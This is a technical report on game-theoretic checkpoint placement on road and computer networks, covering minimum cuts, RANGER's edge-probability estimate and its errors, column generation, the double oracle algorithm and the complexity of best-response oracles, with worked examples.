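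In *Strategic Security Placement*, Tsai and colleagues wrote out the proof for *k* checkpoints and extended it to several sources and several targets of equal value by merging the sources into one node and the targets into another, keeping the streets that lead to them. On a simplified Seoul subway map with 46 stations, one entrance, one target and two checkpoints, the minimum-cut method took 0.02 seconds, while a solver that lists every strategy took 275 seconds. That solver didn't finish any of the harder cases within 20 minutes.

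If guarding costs differ between edges, the minimum cut still gives the answer as long as the defender can partly guard an edge. *Budgeted Adversarial Network Resource Utilization Games* (Zhang and Kapoor, 2022) studies a network operator who spreads traffic over several paths and an adversary who can pay a fraction of an edge's price to capture the same fraction of its traffic. If the adversary's budget is *B* and the cheapest cut costs *C*, the adversary captures a fraction *B*/*C* of the traffic. Zhang and Kapoor leave open the version in which the adversary must choose whole edges and randomise among them, where the knapsack difficulty can return.

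Merging targets works only if the attacker doesn't care which one they reach. When target values differ, the defender has to decide how much to protect each target, and one street may lie on routes to several of them.

### Counting the same capture twice

In many security games, the attacker appears directly at a target, so the defender only has to decide how often to cover each one. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* explains that road networks had no equally simple model because a checkpoint protects a target only indirectly, by blocking some of the paths to it. RANGER, which Tsai and colleagues introduced in *Urban Security*, gets around this by approximating the probability of capture on a path as the sum of the edge probabilities along it.

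Let *x*(*e*) be the probability of a checkpoint on edge *e*, and let *d*(*u*) be the estimated probability of catching an attacker who takes the safest route to node *u*. The linear program, which had already appeared in *Strategic Security Placement*, is equivalent to:

minimise *v*

subject to *T*(*t*) · (1 − *d*(*t*)) ≤ *v* for every target *t* with value *T*(*t*),

*d*(*u*′) ≤ *d*(*u*) + *x*(*e*) for every edge *e* from *u* to *u*′,

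*d*(*s*) = 0 for every source *s*,

Σ *x*(*e*) ≤ *k*, and all *x* and *d* are between 0 and 1.

A map of southern Mumbai with 250 junctions and 600 streets needs only about 850 variables. The program is exact when the defender has one checkpoint. With more, the attacker's true chance of being caught is the probability that at least one checkpoint is on the path, and the sum of the edge probabilities along the path overstates it if the defender ever puts two checkpoints there. The program's optimum can therefore be below the true value of the game, but never above it.

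Take the four-road network from the beginning of the report, with three parallel roads to a target worth 1, a fourth road from there to a target worth 2, and two checkpoints. Let *a* be the probability of guarding each parallel road and *b* the probability of guarding *e*₄. RANGER's program makes both targets equally attractive and uses both checkpoints:

1 − *a* = 2(1 − *a* − *b*) and 3*a* + *b* = 2.

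The solution is *a* = 3/5 and *b* = 1/5. By this estimate, the defender catches the attacker with probability 3/5 on the way to *t*₁ and 4/5 on the way to *t*₂, so the attacker's expected payoff is at most 2/5. But the true value of the game is 4/9, so no defender strategy can hold the attacker to 2/5.

To see what these probabilities really achieve, note that they add up to 2, so the defender must use both checkpoints every time. With probability 1/5, one checkpoint is on *e*₄ and the other is on a parallel road. With the remaining 4/5, both are on parallel roads, and the third road is open all the way to *t*₂. The three possible pairs share this 4/5, so at least one of them has probability 4/15 or more. An attacker who knows the probabilities takes the road which that pair leaves open and expects at least 2 × 4/15 = 8/15. The defender can hold the attacker to 8/15 by using the three pairs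 equally often. (Jain and colleagues print 4/5 as the minimum here, but their own general formula gives 8/15.)

So the defender expects to lose 0.40, actually loses at least 0.53, and could have lost only 0.44. The actual loss also depends on how the defender turns edge probabilities into allocations. Comb sampling, one such method, lays the edge probabilities end to end on a line of length *k* and picks *k* points one unit apart, starting from a random offset. With the roads in the order *e*₁ to *e*₄, it guards *e*₁ and *e*₃ together with probability 2/5. An attacker who takes *e*₂ and continues to *t*₂ then has an expected payoff of 4/5.

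### How large the loss can be

Now let the second target be worth *H* instead of 2. The same two equations give *a* = (*H* + 1)/(2*H* + 1) and *b* = (*H* − 1)/(2*H* + 1). The defender leaves *e*₄ unguarded with probability 1 − *b*, and whenever this happens one parallel road is open. The attacker's best payoff is therefore at least

*H*(1 − *b*)/3 = *H*(*H* + 2) / (3(2*H* + 1)),

which is always more than *H*/6. Meanwhile, the defender could always guard *e*₄ and one random parallel road. The attacker would never reach *t*₂, and would reach *t*₁ with probability 2/3. The exact optimum, from the same symmetry argument as for *H* = 2, is 2*H*/(3(*H* + 1)).

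| Value of *t*₂ | RANGER's estimate of the loss | Least possible loss with its edge probabilities | Optimal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.90 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 16.92 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 166.92 | 0.67 |

As *H* grows, the estimated probability of capture on the way to *t*₂ approaches 1, but *e*₄ is unguarded about half the time. RANGER's estimate hardly changes, even though the actual loss grows without limit.

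In *Strategic Security Placement*, Tsai and colleagues had already used the network with *H* = 2 to show that the estimate could be too optimistic. They also proved a guarantee for placing each checkpoint independently, on edge *e* with probability *x*(*e*)/*k*. If the edge probabilities on a path add up to *p* ≤ 1, the real chance of capture is at least *p* times 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ. This factor is 75 percent for two checkpoints and falls towards 63 percent as *k* grows. On the four roads, independent placement gives the attacker 0.72, partly because both checkpoints may land on the same road.

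The guarantee allows an unlimited loss because it applies to the surviving value, which is the total value of all targets minus the expected damage. With *H* = 1,000, the targets are worth 1,001 in total, and an optimal defender keeps about 1,000.3. A defender who keeps three quarters of that amount meets the guarantee but suffers expected damage of about 250, compared with 0.67 at the optimum.

Jain and colleagues measured how often this matters. They ran 30 trials on each of several graphs with two checkpoints and three targets, and drew random target values of up to 1,000. They converted RANGER's edge probabilities into allocations by comb sampling, found the attacker's true best response, and compared the defender's loss with the optimum.

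| Graph | Junctions | Trials with a suboptimal result | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai streets | 45 | 90% | 215 | 721 |
| Mumbai streets | 129 | 100% | 250 | 489 |
| Chain of parallel roads | 10 | 30% | 210 | 472 |
| Chain of parallel roads | 20 | 37% | 259 | 599 |
| Every node linked to all later ones | 10 | 100% | 191 | 273 |
| Every node linked to all later ones | 20 | 100% | 80 | 117 |

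The average error of 215 on the smaller street map is 43% of the average target's value of 500. Jain and colleagues concluded that RANGER was unsuitable for real deployments. Some of the error may come from comb sampling, since other allocations with the same edge probabilities can do better, as in the four-road example.

Tsai and colleagues had gotten much better results on 1,000 small random graphs, where their program gave the same solution as an exact solver 84 percent of the time. But those graphs had at most 20 edges and the defender had up to 20 checkpoints, so the defender could probably block every route in many of them.

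### A fixed number of checkpoints, or an average

RANGER's estimate would be correct if the limit of *k* checkpoints applied only on average. Suppose the defender draws a number *r* uniformly between 0 and 1 and guards every edge from *u* to *u*′ for which *d*(*u*) ≤ *r* < *d*(*u*′). A path to target *t* starts at a node with *d* = 0 and ends at one with *d*(*t*). If *r* is below *d*(*t*), some edge on the path must go from a node with *d* ≤ *r* to one with *d* > *r*, and that edge has a checkpoint. The defender therefore catches the attacker with probability at least *d*(*t*), and guards each edge *e* with probability at most *x*(*e*).

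On the four roads with *H* = 2, the defender guards all three parallel roads with probability 3/5, only *e*₄ with probability 1/5, and nothing the rest of the time. This strategy uses two checkpoints on average and limits the attacker to 2/5, matching RANGER's estimate exactly. But it needs three checkpoints on most days, which a police force with two teams cannot provide.

Dahan, Amin and Jaillet (2018), in *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*, proved a more general result for acyclic networks, allowing each path to need a different probability of capture. A suitable allocation exists if no path's required probability exceeds the sum of its edge probabilities, and if the requirements of any two paths that cross add up to the same total after the paths swap their remaining stretches. In their game, the defender pays for each guarded edge and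 can guard any number of them. Both players' equilibrium strategies can then be computed in polynomial time, starting from a standard minimum-cost flow problem.

*Decomposition of Probability Marginals for Security Games in Max-Flow/Min-Cut Systems* (2022) applies this approach to deterrence. The higher an attacker's travel costs on a route, the lower the risk of capture needed to deter them from taking it. The defender looks for the least costly set of edge probabilities that makes every route unattractive.

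### When a turn has to depend on an earlier one

Converting to edge probabilities can also lose information about the attacker's strategy. In the two-fork example, the defender covers either the upper or the lower side throughout. The payoff here is all-or-nothing, with a target worth 1. The table compares three ways for the attacker to choose a route. All three use each road with probability 1/2, so they have the same flow.

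| Attacker's strategy | Chance of success if the defender is on either side |
|---|---|
| Toss one coin and stay on that side | 1/2 |
| Toss a new coin at each fork | 1/4 |
| Toss one coin and switch sides at the second fork | 0 |

The first is the attacker's only equilibrium strategy. To succeed half the time against a defender on the lower side, the attacker must choose upper-upper with probability at least 1/2. To do the same against a defender on the upper side, the attacker must choose lower-lower with probability at least 1/2.

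An attacker who draws the two turns separately can guarantee a success probability of at most 1/4, which is half the value of the game, whatever the odds at each fork. If the probabilities of going up at the two forks are *a* and *b*, the attacker succeeds with probability *ab* against one defender choice and (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) against the other. Their product is *a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller of the two is at most 1/4.

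Černý and colleagues explain that memory is needed because an attacker who took the upper road and is still free at the second fork knows that the defender is on the lower side, and should stay up. They point out that this also matters for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. A program that receives only the attacker's current position as input can't represent the equilibrium, however long it trains.

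In this example, the attacker can switch sides but the defender can't. Černý and colleagues conjecture that some equilibrium without memory always exists if both players can use the same edges, all targets are worth the same and an interception requires both players to be on the same edge. Their experiments support this, but they have not proved it, and they report counterexamples with unequal target values. For all-or-nothing payoffs they therefore return to probabilities of whole paths, generating paths only as needed to keep the list short.

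## Column generation and the double oracle: growing a small game until it is enough

The linear program over whole paths and allocations is too large to write down, but an optimal solution usually leaves nearly all of its variables at zero. Column generation therefore starts with a program that has only a few variables, solves it, and uses the solution to find the missing variable that would help most. (The method gets its name because each variable is a column in the program's table of coefficients.) The double oracle does the same for both players at once.

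### When only one list is too long

A town has one target, worth 1, that an attacker can reach from the source by a northern or a southern side. On each side the road splits in two and rejoins ten times in a row, then crosses a bridge to the target. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths per side and 2,048 overall, but only 42 streets, counting the bridges. The defender has one checkpoint and therefore 42 allocations. The two bridges form a minimum cut, so the value of the game is 1/2 by the rule in the last section.

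The attacker's linear program has one variable for each path and one constraint for each allocation, so here it has many variables but only 42 constraints. Column generation keeps all the constraints but only the variables for a short list of paths. Leaving a path out is the same as fixing its probability at zero, which can't help the attacker, so the optimum *w* of the smaller program is never above the value *V* of the full game.

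The dual variables *x*ᵢ of the allocation constraints form a mixed strategy for the defender, which is optimal as long as the attacker keeps to the list. Now let the attacker move a small probability δ to a missing path *j* and scale down the other probabilities to make room. If the defender goes on playing *x*, the attacker gives up δ*w* and gains δ times the expected payoff of path *j*. The net gain per unit of probability is

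*r*ⱼ = *T*ⱼ Σᵢ *m*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ − *w*.

As before, *T*ⱼ is the value of the target and *m*ᵢⱼ is 1 if allocation *i* misses path *j*. The net gain *r*ⱼ is the path's reduced cost. In general, a variable's reduced cost is its coefficient in the objective minus its coefficients in the constraints, each multiplied by that constraint's dual variable. *Learning to Control Stabilization in Column Generation* (2026) gives this formula for a program that minimises a cost, where a useful column has a negative reduced cost. The attacker maximises, so here a useful path has a positive one.

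Because *w* is the same for every path, the path with the largest reduced cost is the one with the highest expected payoff against *x*. Finding the best missing column therefore means computing the attacker's best response to the defender's current mixture. In linear programming, this is the pricing problem, and the procedure that solves it is an oracle. With one checkpoint, a shortest-path search solves it.

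Let *u* be the payoff of the best response. The defender can hold the attacker to *u* by playing *x*, so *V* lies between *w* and *u*. The gap, *u* − *w*, is the largest reduced cost. If it is zero, no path pays the attacker more than *w* against *x*, including paths that were never on the list, so the solution to the small program also solves the full game. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the new path to the list and solves the program again.

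As the list grows, *w* never falls. The upper bound *u* can rise or fall, so it makes sense to keep the lowest value found so far and the defender strategy that produced it. *Imperfect Is Perfect* (2026), on routes that serve a set of customers, uses the same two bounds with the directions reversed, because its aim is to minimise a cost.

If the list for the two-bridge network starts with one northern path, the defender can always stop the attacker on it, so *w* = 0. If the solver puts the checkpoint on the north bridge, every southern path has a payoff of 1, and one of them joins the list. With one path on each side, *w* rises to 1/2, and the defender guards each path half the time. If the solver guards them at the bridges, no path earns more than 1/2 and the run ends. But it could equally well choose an ordinary street on each path. The attacker can then avoid both streets by taking the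 other branch where the route splits around one of them, so the new path has a payoff of 1 and a reduced cost of 1/2.

Adding this path is useful because it forces the defender to abandon a bad mixture, but it doesn't raise *w*, which already equals the value of the full game. A positive reduced cost shows only that the attacker would gain if the defender didn't react.

The attacker never needs more paths than the defender has allocations, because a linear program of this form always has an optimal solution that gives positive probability to at most that many paths. The limit is 42 paths here, and 600 when the defender places a single checkpoint on one of southern Mumbai's 600 streets.

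The list of routes can even be infinite. Hu, Jin and Yang (2026), in *The Price of Covertness*, study a vehicle that crosses water with an uncertain current and must reach its target by a deadline, while giving a defender as little statistical evidence of its presence as possible. The vehicle's possible routes form a continuum. The defender divides a sensing budget among several sites, but in this model loses nothing by putting the whole budget on one site chosen at random, so the defender's list needs only one entry per site.

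Each pricing step solves a dynamic-programming equation to find the route that reveals the least evidence to the current mixture of sensors. In a game with four sites, Hu and colleagues needed seven calls to this oracle. The vehicle's final strategy used four of the seven routes, and the two bounds agreed to within 0.4 percent of the game's value. These bounds apply to the problem on a grid, which adds its own error. For example, the fastest crossing took 7.22 time units on the grid and 7.02 in open water.

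### Growing both lists

On the Mumbai map with four checkpoints, the attacker's program has too many constraints as well as too many variables. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) addresses the same difficulty in a robot problem. A robot with a map of a building has to cross it while an adversary watches through sensors that the robot can't detect. The robot corresponds to the attacker and the adversary to the defender. The robot incurs a penalty for each step and a further penalty for each position where it is observed, from 20 next to a sensor down to 10 at the edge of its range.

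One test used a map of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University laid out for robot laser tag. The adversary had one sensor, which could go in any of four locations and face any of eight directions. With only 32 placements, the one-sided method works well. It keeps all the placements and generates the robot's routes with Dijkstra's algorithm. In the solution, the adversary used four placements with probabilities 0.18, 0.42, 0.11 and 0.28, and a few others with the small remainder.

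Two sensors can be placed in 100 positions in 4,950 ways, and each placement needs its own table of costs for the whole map. On the finest grid that McMahan and colleagues used, a table had almost a million entries, and 32 tables took about 236 megabytes. They therefore generated the sensor placements as needed too. Their payoffs are additive, so a program with edge probabilities could also solve the game, but the double oracle was at least ten times faster on the instances where they ran both.

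Here is the algorithm in terms of the checkpoint game. *X* is the list of allocations, *A* is the list of paths, and all payoffs are the attacker's.

```
start with at least one allocation in X and one path in A
repeat
    solve the restricted game on X and A:
        x = defender's mixture, a = attacker's mixture, r = value
    defender's oracle: among ALL allocations, find the one
        with the lowest payoff against a; call that payoff L
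    attacker's oracle: among ALL paths, find the one
        with the highest payoff against x; call that payoff U
    if U − L ≤ ε, return x and a
    add the two answers to X and A
```

The restricted game is small enough to solve with the linear program from the beginning of the report. Only the oracles search the full sets of strategies, and each computes a best response to an opponent who mixes over a short list.

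In linear-programming terms, the algorithm adds columns (variables) and constraints in the same round. A new path is a variable in the attacker's program and a constraint in the defender's, and a new allocation is the reverse. Some authors also call the two-sided method column generation, as *Modelling Network Resilience* (2026) does.

### Why it stops, and what an early stop is worth

In every round, the value *V* of the full game lies between *L* and *U*. *V* is at least *L* because the defender's oracle has searched all the allocations and found none that holds an attacker who plays *a* below *L*. *V* is at most *U* because the attacker's oracle has searched all the paths and found none that gets the attacker more than *U* against a defender who plays *x*.

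The restricted value *r* lies in the same interval. Against *a*, the defender can achieve *r* with the allocations on the list, and a search over all allocations can only lower the payoff, so *L* ≤ *r*. By the same reasoning *U* ≥ *r*. The width of the interval is

*U* − *L* = (*U* − *r*) + (*r* − *L*),

which is the equilibrium gap, the attacker's possible gain plus the defender's.

To prove that the algorithm stops, consider a round in which both answers are already on the lists. Since *x* and *a* are an equilibrium of the restricted game, no listed allocation has a payoff below *r* against *a*, and no listed path has a payoff above *r* against *x*. So *L* = *r* = *U*. Neither player can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so *x* and *a* are an equilibrium of that game and *r* is its value.

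At least one of the two answers is therefore new whenever the gap is positive. Both players have finitely many pure strategies, so the gap must reach zero, at the latest when both lists are complete. For the two-bridge network, starting with one path and one checkpoint, the algorithm could add strategies in up to 41 + 2,047 = 2,088 rounds. Real runs are usually far shorter, although *Modelling Network Resilience* describes a network game in which the number of rounds grows exponentially.

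With continuous strategy sets, the double oracle could keep adding new strategies forever. Adam, Horčík and colleagues proved that it still converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with continuous payoffs if the strategy sets are compact (for sets of points in ordinary space, closed and bounded).

The bounds also make it safe to stop early. If *L* = 0.48 and *U* = 0.50, a defender who plays *x* loses at most 0.50 on average, and no strategy can guarantee an average loss below 0.48. The two guarantees don't depend on each other, so the best *x* and the best *a* can come from different rounds. The restricted value is a less useful guide because it may be above or below *V* when both lists are incomplete. In the one-sided method, any error is always in the same direction.

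All this depends on exact oracles. Any path that earns more than *r* against *x* is worth adding, even if a better one exists, but its payoff is not an upper bound on *V*. If an approximate search finds no such path, one may still exist.

The proof holds for any starting lists. *CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to help a defender who must repeatedly solve similar games as target values and inspection costs change. Wang and colleagues train a program on solved games to predict which pure strategies will be useful in the next one, and start the double oracle with those. A poor prediction slows the method but can't produce a wrong answer, because the oracles still search every strategy in the new game. In tests with up to 9,880 pure strategies per player, the method needed fewer oracle calls than a run with a generic start. The paper also shows that if no entry in the payoff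 table changes by more than δ, the equilibrium gap of an old pair of strategies changes by at most 2δ. The defender can therefore calculate how much further from equilibrium the old strategies might be before solving the new game.

In 2011, Jain and colleagues applied the double oracle to the checkpoint game in an algorithm called RUGGED. In *Layered Graph Security Games*, Černý and colleagues use it for games in which both players choose paths, and stop when the gap falls below 0.001. The method also works with the additive payoff of *Contested Route Planning*, where the attacker's oracle is a shortest-path search and the defender's is a knapsack problem.

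### The two bridges, round by round

The run below starts with one northern path, N, and a checkpoint on the north bridge. Each oracle returns a strategy that is already on its list if no other does better.

| Round | Paths | Checkpoints | Restricted value | *L* | *U* | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | north bridge | 0 | 0 | 1 | southern path S |
| 2 | N, S | north bridge | 1 | 0 | 1 | south bridge |
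| 3 | N, S | both bridges | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | nothing |

In round 1 the checkpoint stops the only path on the list. The defender can't improve on this, but the attacker's oracle finds that any southern path would succeed. In round 2 the attacker always takes S, and the defender's oracle adds the south bridge. In round 3 each player chooses a side by tossing a coin. No checkpoint can stop both N and S, so the defender can't do better than catch the attacker half the time. Every path crosses one of the bridges, so the attacker can't do better either. The run ends with two of the 2,048 paths and two of the 42 checkpoints.

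This depended on a lucky choice in round 2. The attacker was taking S every time, and S has eleven streets, counting the bridge. A checkpoint on any of them would have stopped the attacker, so all eleven were best responses. The oracle could instead have returned the street that S takes at its first split.

| Round | Paths | Checkpoints | Restricted value | *L* | *U* | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
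| 2 | N, S | north bridge | 1 | 0 | 1 | side street |
| 3 | N, S | north bridge, side street | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | southern path S′ |
| 4 | N, S, S′ | north bridge, side street | 1 | 0 | 1 | south bridge |
| 5 | N, S, S′ | north bridge, side street, south bridge | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | nothing |

In the restricted game of round 3, the side street is as good as the bridge, because S is the only southern path on the list. But the attacker's oracle searches all the paths and finds S′, which avoids both checkpoints by taking the other street at the first split and then following S. In round 4 the attacker always takes S′, and this time the defender's oracle returns the bridge. In round 5 the defender splits the probability between the two bridges and never uses the side street. Choosing the side street instead of the bridge added two rounds, one path and one checkpoint.

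The attacker's strategy in round 3, an even mixture of N and S, was already optimal, since it guarantees 1/2. The algorithm could not confirm this until the upper bound came down from 1. In round 4 the lower bound drops back to 0, so a program that kept only the latest bounds would lose the lower bound of 1/2 from round 3.

In round 4, the oracle could have made a second bad choice by returning the street that S′ takes at the first split. Each of the three checkpoints then stops exactly one of the three paths, so both players mix evenly and the restricted value is 2/3. The south bridge and the nine streets that S and S′ share are all best responses to this mixture, because each stops both paths. The run ends in round 6 if the oracle returns the bridge, but if it returns one of the nine streets, the attacker again has a way around.

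The south bridge is on all 1,024 southern paths and each ordinary street is on only 512, but a best response depends only on the paths the attacker currently uses. The restricted game can also have ties. In round 4, for instance, every defender mixture is optimal because nothing on the list stops S′. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves that unfavourable tie-breaking makes the number of rounds exponential in some games.

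### When the game is not zero-sum

The bounds require the attacker's gain to be the defender's loss, so that *U* is both the most the attacker can earn against *x* and the most the defender can lose by playing *x*. If the two players have separate payoffs, the attacker's best response gives only the attacker's payoff, and the defender may lose much more or much less. Such games can also have several equilibria with different payoffs, so there may be no single value to bracket. Zhang and Sandholm point out that even finding an equilibrium of the restricted game is hard in general.

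Part of the proof still holds. If neither oracle can improve on the current strategies, they are a Nash equilibrium of the full game. But this equilibrium may not be the solution the defender wants, as in this game, where each player has two choices. The defender chooses the row and the attacker chooses the column. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff, and the second is the attacker's.

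| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up always gives the defender 1 more than Down. The attacker's best response to Up is Left, so a double oracle that starts with Up and Left stops at once, and the defender gets 2. But if the defender can commit to a mixed strategy that the attacker observes, playing Down slightly more than half the time makes the attacker prefer Right, and the defender gets almost 3.5. This requires Down, which a best-response oracle will never return because it is not a best response to any attacker strategy.

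In *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules*, Jain, Kardeş and colleagues (2010) solve a game of this kind with an algorithm called ASPEN. The defender assigns air marshals to tours of several flights, and an attacker who knows how likely each flight is to be guarded chooses one to attack. Each player has one payoff if that flight is guarded and another if it is not. The attacker has a short list of options, but 10 marshals and 100,000 possible tours give the defender about 2.8 × 10⁴³ combinations.

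The probability of guarding each flight does not fully describe the defender's options, for the same reason that edge probabilities failed in the checkpoint game. In one of the paper's examples, five flights form a ring, each tour covers two neighbouring flights, and no flight may have two marshals. At most two tours fit without overlapping, so the defender can cover only four flights at a time. If it covers all five equally, each is guarded with probability at most 0.8. An earlier algorithm that worked with flight probabilities reported full coverage of all five.

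For each flight the attacker might target, ASPEN finds the defender's best mixture among those that make that flight the attacker's best choice. It then takes the best result over all the flights. Each of these problems is a linear program with one variable for each combination of tours, and column generation can solve it. The reduced cost still comes from the dual variables, but pricing no longer finds a best response. A new combination may be worth adding because it makes other flights less attractive to the attacker, even if it leaves the attacked flight unguarded. Jain, Kardeş and colleagues turn the dual variables into a cost for each flight and find the best combination by solving a minimum-cost flow problem on a network of tours.

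The method is a form of branch and price, which *Column Generation with Domain-Independent Dynamic Programming* (2025) defines as column generation inside a branch-and-bound search. This search splits a problem by a discrete choice and skips the branches that can't beat the best solution so far. In ASPEN, the choice is which flight the attacker targets. For each flight, ASPEN uses a simplified game with relaxed rules on tours to get an optimistic estimate of the defender's payoff. It tries the flights from the highest estimate to the lowest, and stops when the best result so far is at least as good as the next estimate.

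This approach works only when the attacker has few choices, which is rare in path games. Vaněk, Yin and colleagues (2012), in *Game-theoretic Resource Allocation for Malicious Packet Detection in Computer Networks*, consider an intruder who controls several computers and uses each to attack one target or none. A detected intruder incurs a penalty that doesn't benefit the defender, so the game is not zero-sum. With five computers and five targets, the intruder has 6⁵ = 7,776 pure strategies. Solving the game exactly requires one non-linear program per strategy, each with thousands of constraints. Vaněk and colleagues therefore also solve a version with the penalty set to zero, which makes the game zero-sum and much easier to solve but introduces some error into the defender's strategy.

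## Finding one best path or allocation

The double oracle can confirm an equilibrium only if it can find an exact best response for each player. Finding these responses is usually the slowest step. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, both oracles took considerably longer per round than solving the restricted game. The difficulty of the search depends mainly on whether the payoff is additive or all-or-nothing.

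### Additive payoffs

With an additive payoff, an ordinary route planner can serve as the attacker's oracle. In *Contested Route Planning*, Černý and colleagues give each road *e* a travel time *T*(*e*) and a penalty *P*(*e*) that the vehicle pays if the road is disrupted. Let *h*(*e*) be the probability that the defender disrupts the road, which is the total probability of the disruption plans that include it. The vehicle's best response is the shortest path when each road has length

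ℓ(*e*) = *T*(*e*) + *P*(*e*)*h*(*e*).

A road that takes 4 minutes, carries a penalty of 10 and is disrupted 30 percent of the time has length 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 7. The vehicle does better on a 6-minute road that the defender never disrupts. No length is negative, so Dijkstra's algorithm can find the shortest path. So can A*, a faster variant that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to search towards the target. That estimate must never be too high. Penalties only make roads longer, so an estimate that meets this condition for travel times alone still meets it when penalties are added. Černý and colleagues used A* on a map of Southern California with 56,410 junctions and 158,676 roads.

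The defender's best response is a knapsack problem. The weight of road *e* is the cost of disrupting it, and its value is *P*(*e*)*f*(*e*), where *f*(*e*) is the probability that the vehicle uses the road. If the vehicle takes a road half the time and the penalty is 10, disrupting it is worth 5. (The published formula for the value also includes travel time. The vehicle spends that time whether or not the road is disrupted, so including it would make long, busy roads look like better choices than they are.)

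### Stopping as many paths as possible

In the all-or-nothing checkpoint game, the defender's oracle receives a list of attacker paths, where path *j* has probability *a*ⱼ and leads to a target worth *T*ⱼ. It must place *k* checkpoints to maximize the total *T*ⱼ*a*ⱼ of the paths they stop. Each path counts only once, even if it crosses several checkpoints, so the value of a checkpoint depends on where the others are.

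Jain and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard by showing that a fast oracle would also solve the set cover problem. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether *k* sets from a given collection together include every element of a larger set. In their example, the elements are 1, 2 and 3, and the collection contains {1, 2}, {1, 3} and the three single-element sets.

The corresponding road network has a source *s*, a junction *v* and a target *t*. Every element has its own street from *s* to *v* and its own street from *v* to *t*. Each set with more than one element becomes a loop that leaves *v* and returns to it. The attacker has one path for each element, which goes around every loop whose set contains that element:

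- path 1 uses *e*₁, *e*₁₂, *e*₁₃ and *e*₁′
- path 2 uses *e*₂, *e*₁₂ and *e*₂′
- path 3 uses *e*₃, *e*₁₃ and *e*₃′

A checkpoint on *e*₁₂ stops paths 1 and 2, and one on *e*₁₃ stops paths 1 and 3. Every other street is on only one path. Checkpoints on both *e*₁₂ and *e*₁₃ stop all three paths, just as the sets {1, 2} and {1, 3} together cover all three elements. In general, *k* checkpoints can stop every path on the list exactly when *k* sets can cover every element.

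A real attacker would skip the loops, but the proof doesn't depend on them. It also works if the shared streets lie one after another along the road and each street has a separate bypass for every path that should avoid it.

In practice, the oracle is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let λ(*e*) be 1 if there is a checkpoint on street *e*, and let *z*ⱼ be 1 if the allocation stops path *j*:

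maximise Σⱼ *T*ⱼ*a*ⱼ*z*ⱼ

subject to *z*ⱼ ≤ Σ λ(*e*), summed over the streets of path *j*, for every listed path *j*,

Σ λ(*e*) ≤ *k*, summed over all streets,

λ(*e*) is 0 or 1, and 0 ≤ *z*ⱼ ≤ 1.

The first constraint keeps *z*ⱼ at zero unless the path has a checkpoint. The second limits the number of checkpoints. The upper limit of 1 on *z*ⱼ means a second checkpoint on the same path adds nothing. The solver always raises *z*ⱼ as far as the constraints allow, which is to 0 or 1 when the λ(*e*) are whole numbers, so only the λ(*e*) need to be restricted to whole numbers.

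That restriction makes the program hard. Suppose each pair of three paths shares a street, with a different street for each pair. If λ could be 1/2 on all three shared streets, every path would cross two half-checkpoints and count as stopped, using 1.5 checkpoints in total. Because checkpoints can't be split, the defender needs two.

### Avoiding as many allocations as possible

The attacker's oracle has to find the path with the highest expected payoff against a list of allocations. Jain and colleagues show that this is NP-hard by reducing 3-SAT to it. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "*x*₁ is true, or *x*₂ is false, or *x*₃ is false", each made up of three conditions called literals. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause.

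The proof uses a chain of junctions joined by parallel streets. Each clause becomes a stage with three streets, one for each of its literals. The clause stages are followed by one stage for each of the *n* variables, with two streets labelled "true" and "false". The defender has 2*n* allocations, one for each possible literal, and plays them with equal probability. Each allocation guards every street that carries its literal, in any stage.

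In the variable stages, the attacker has to use one of the two literals of every variable. At least *n* of the 2*n* allocations therefore stop any given path, so the attacker escapes with probability at most 1/2. To reach 1/2, the attacker must never use both literals of the same variable. The streets chosen in the clause stages then give consistent values that satisfy every clause. A path with an escape probability of 1/2 exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

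Jain and colleagues use an example with four variables and two clauses, the clause above and "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or *x*₄ is true". If the attacker takes the *x*₁ street in both clause stages and "true" in all four variable stages, four of the eight allocations stop the path. If the attacker instead takes "*x*₂ is false" in the first clause stage and "*x*₂ is true" in the second, at least five allocations stop the path, so the chance of escape is at most 3/8.

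The MILP for the attacker finds the best path to one target *t*. Let γ(*e*) be 1 if the path uses street *e*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if allocation *i* stops the path:

maximise *T*(*t*) · Σᵢ *x*ᵢ(1 − *y*ᵢ)

subject to one unit of flow γ leaving the source and one unit arriving at *t*,

inflow = outflow at every other junction,

*y*ᵢ ≥ γ(*e*) for every listed allocation *i* and every street *e* that it guards,

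γ(*e*) is 0 or 1, and *y*ᵢ ≥ 0.

The flow constraints make the chosen streets form a path. The next constraint raises *y*ᵢ to 1 if the path uses a street that allocation *i* guards. Otherwise the solver leaves *y*ᵢ at zero, because a higher value would only reduce the payoff. If there are several sources, an extra node that leads to all of them can serve as the single source. On a map with cycles, the solution may include a separate closed loop, but removing it never lowers the attacker's payoff, because the loop can only raise some *y*ᵢ.

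Jain and colleagues solve this program once for each target and keep the best path. In *Layered Graph Security Games*, Černý and colleagues combine all the targets in one program. Each target has an extra variable that can't exceed either the flow into that target or the path's probability of escape. Their defender also moves, so the defender's program has flow constraints instead of the checkpoint version's limit of *k*.

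Both programs grow during a run. Each new attacker path adds one variable and one constraint to the defender's program. Each new allocation of *k* checkpoints adds one variable and *k* constraints to the attacker's program. With 300 allocations of four checkpoints, the attacker's program has 300 variables *y*ᵢ and 1,200 constraints that link them to streets. Strategies with probability zero don't affect the answer, so only the strategies in the opponent's support, those played with positive probability, need these variables and constraints.

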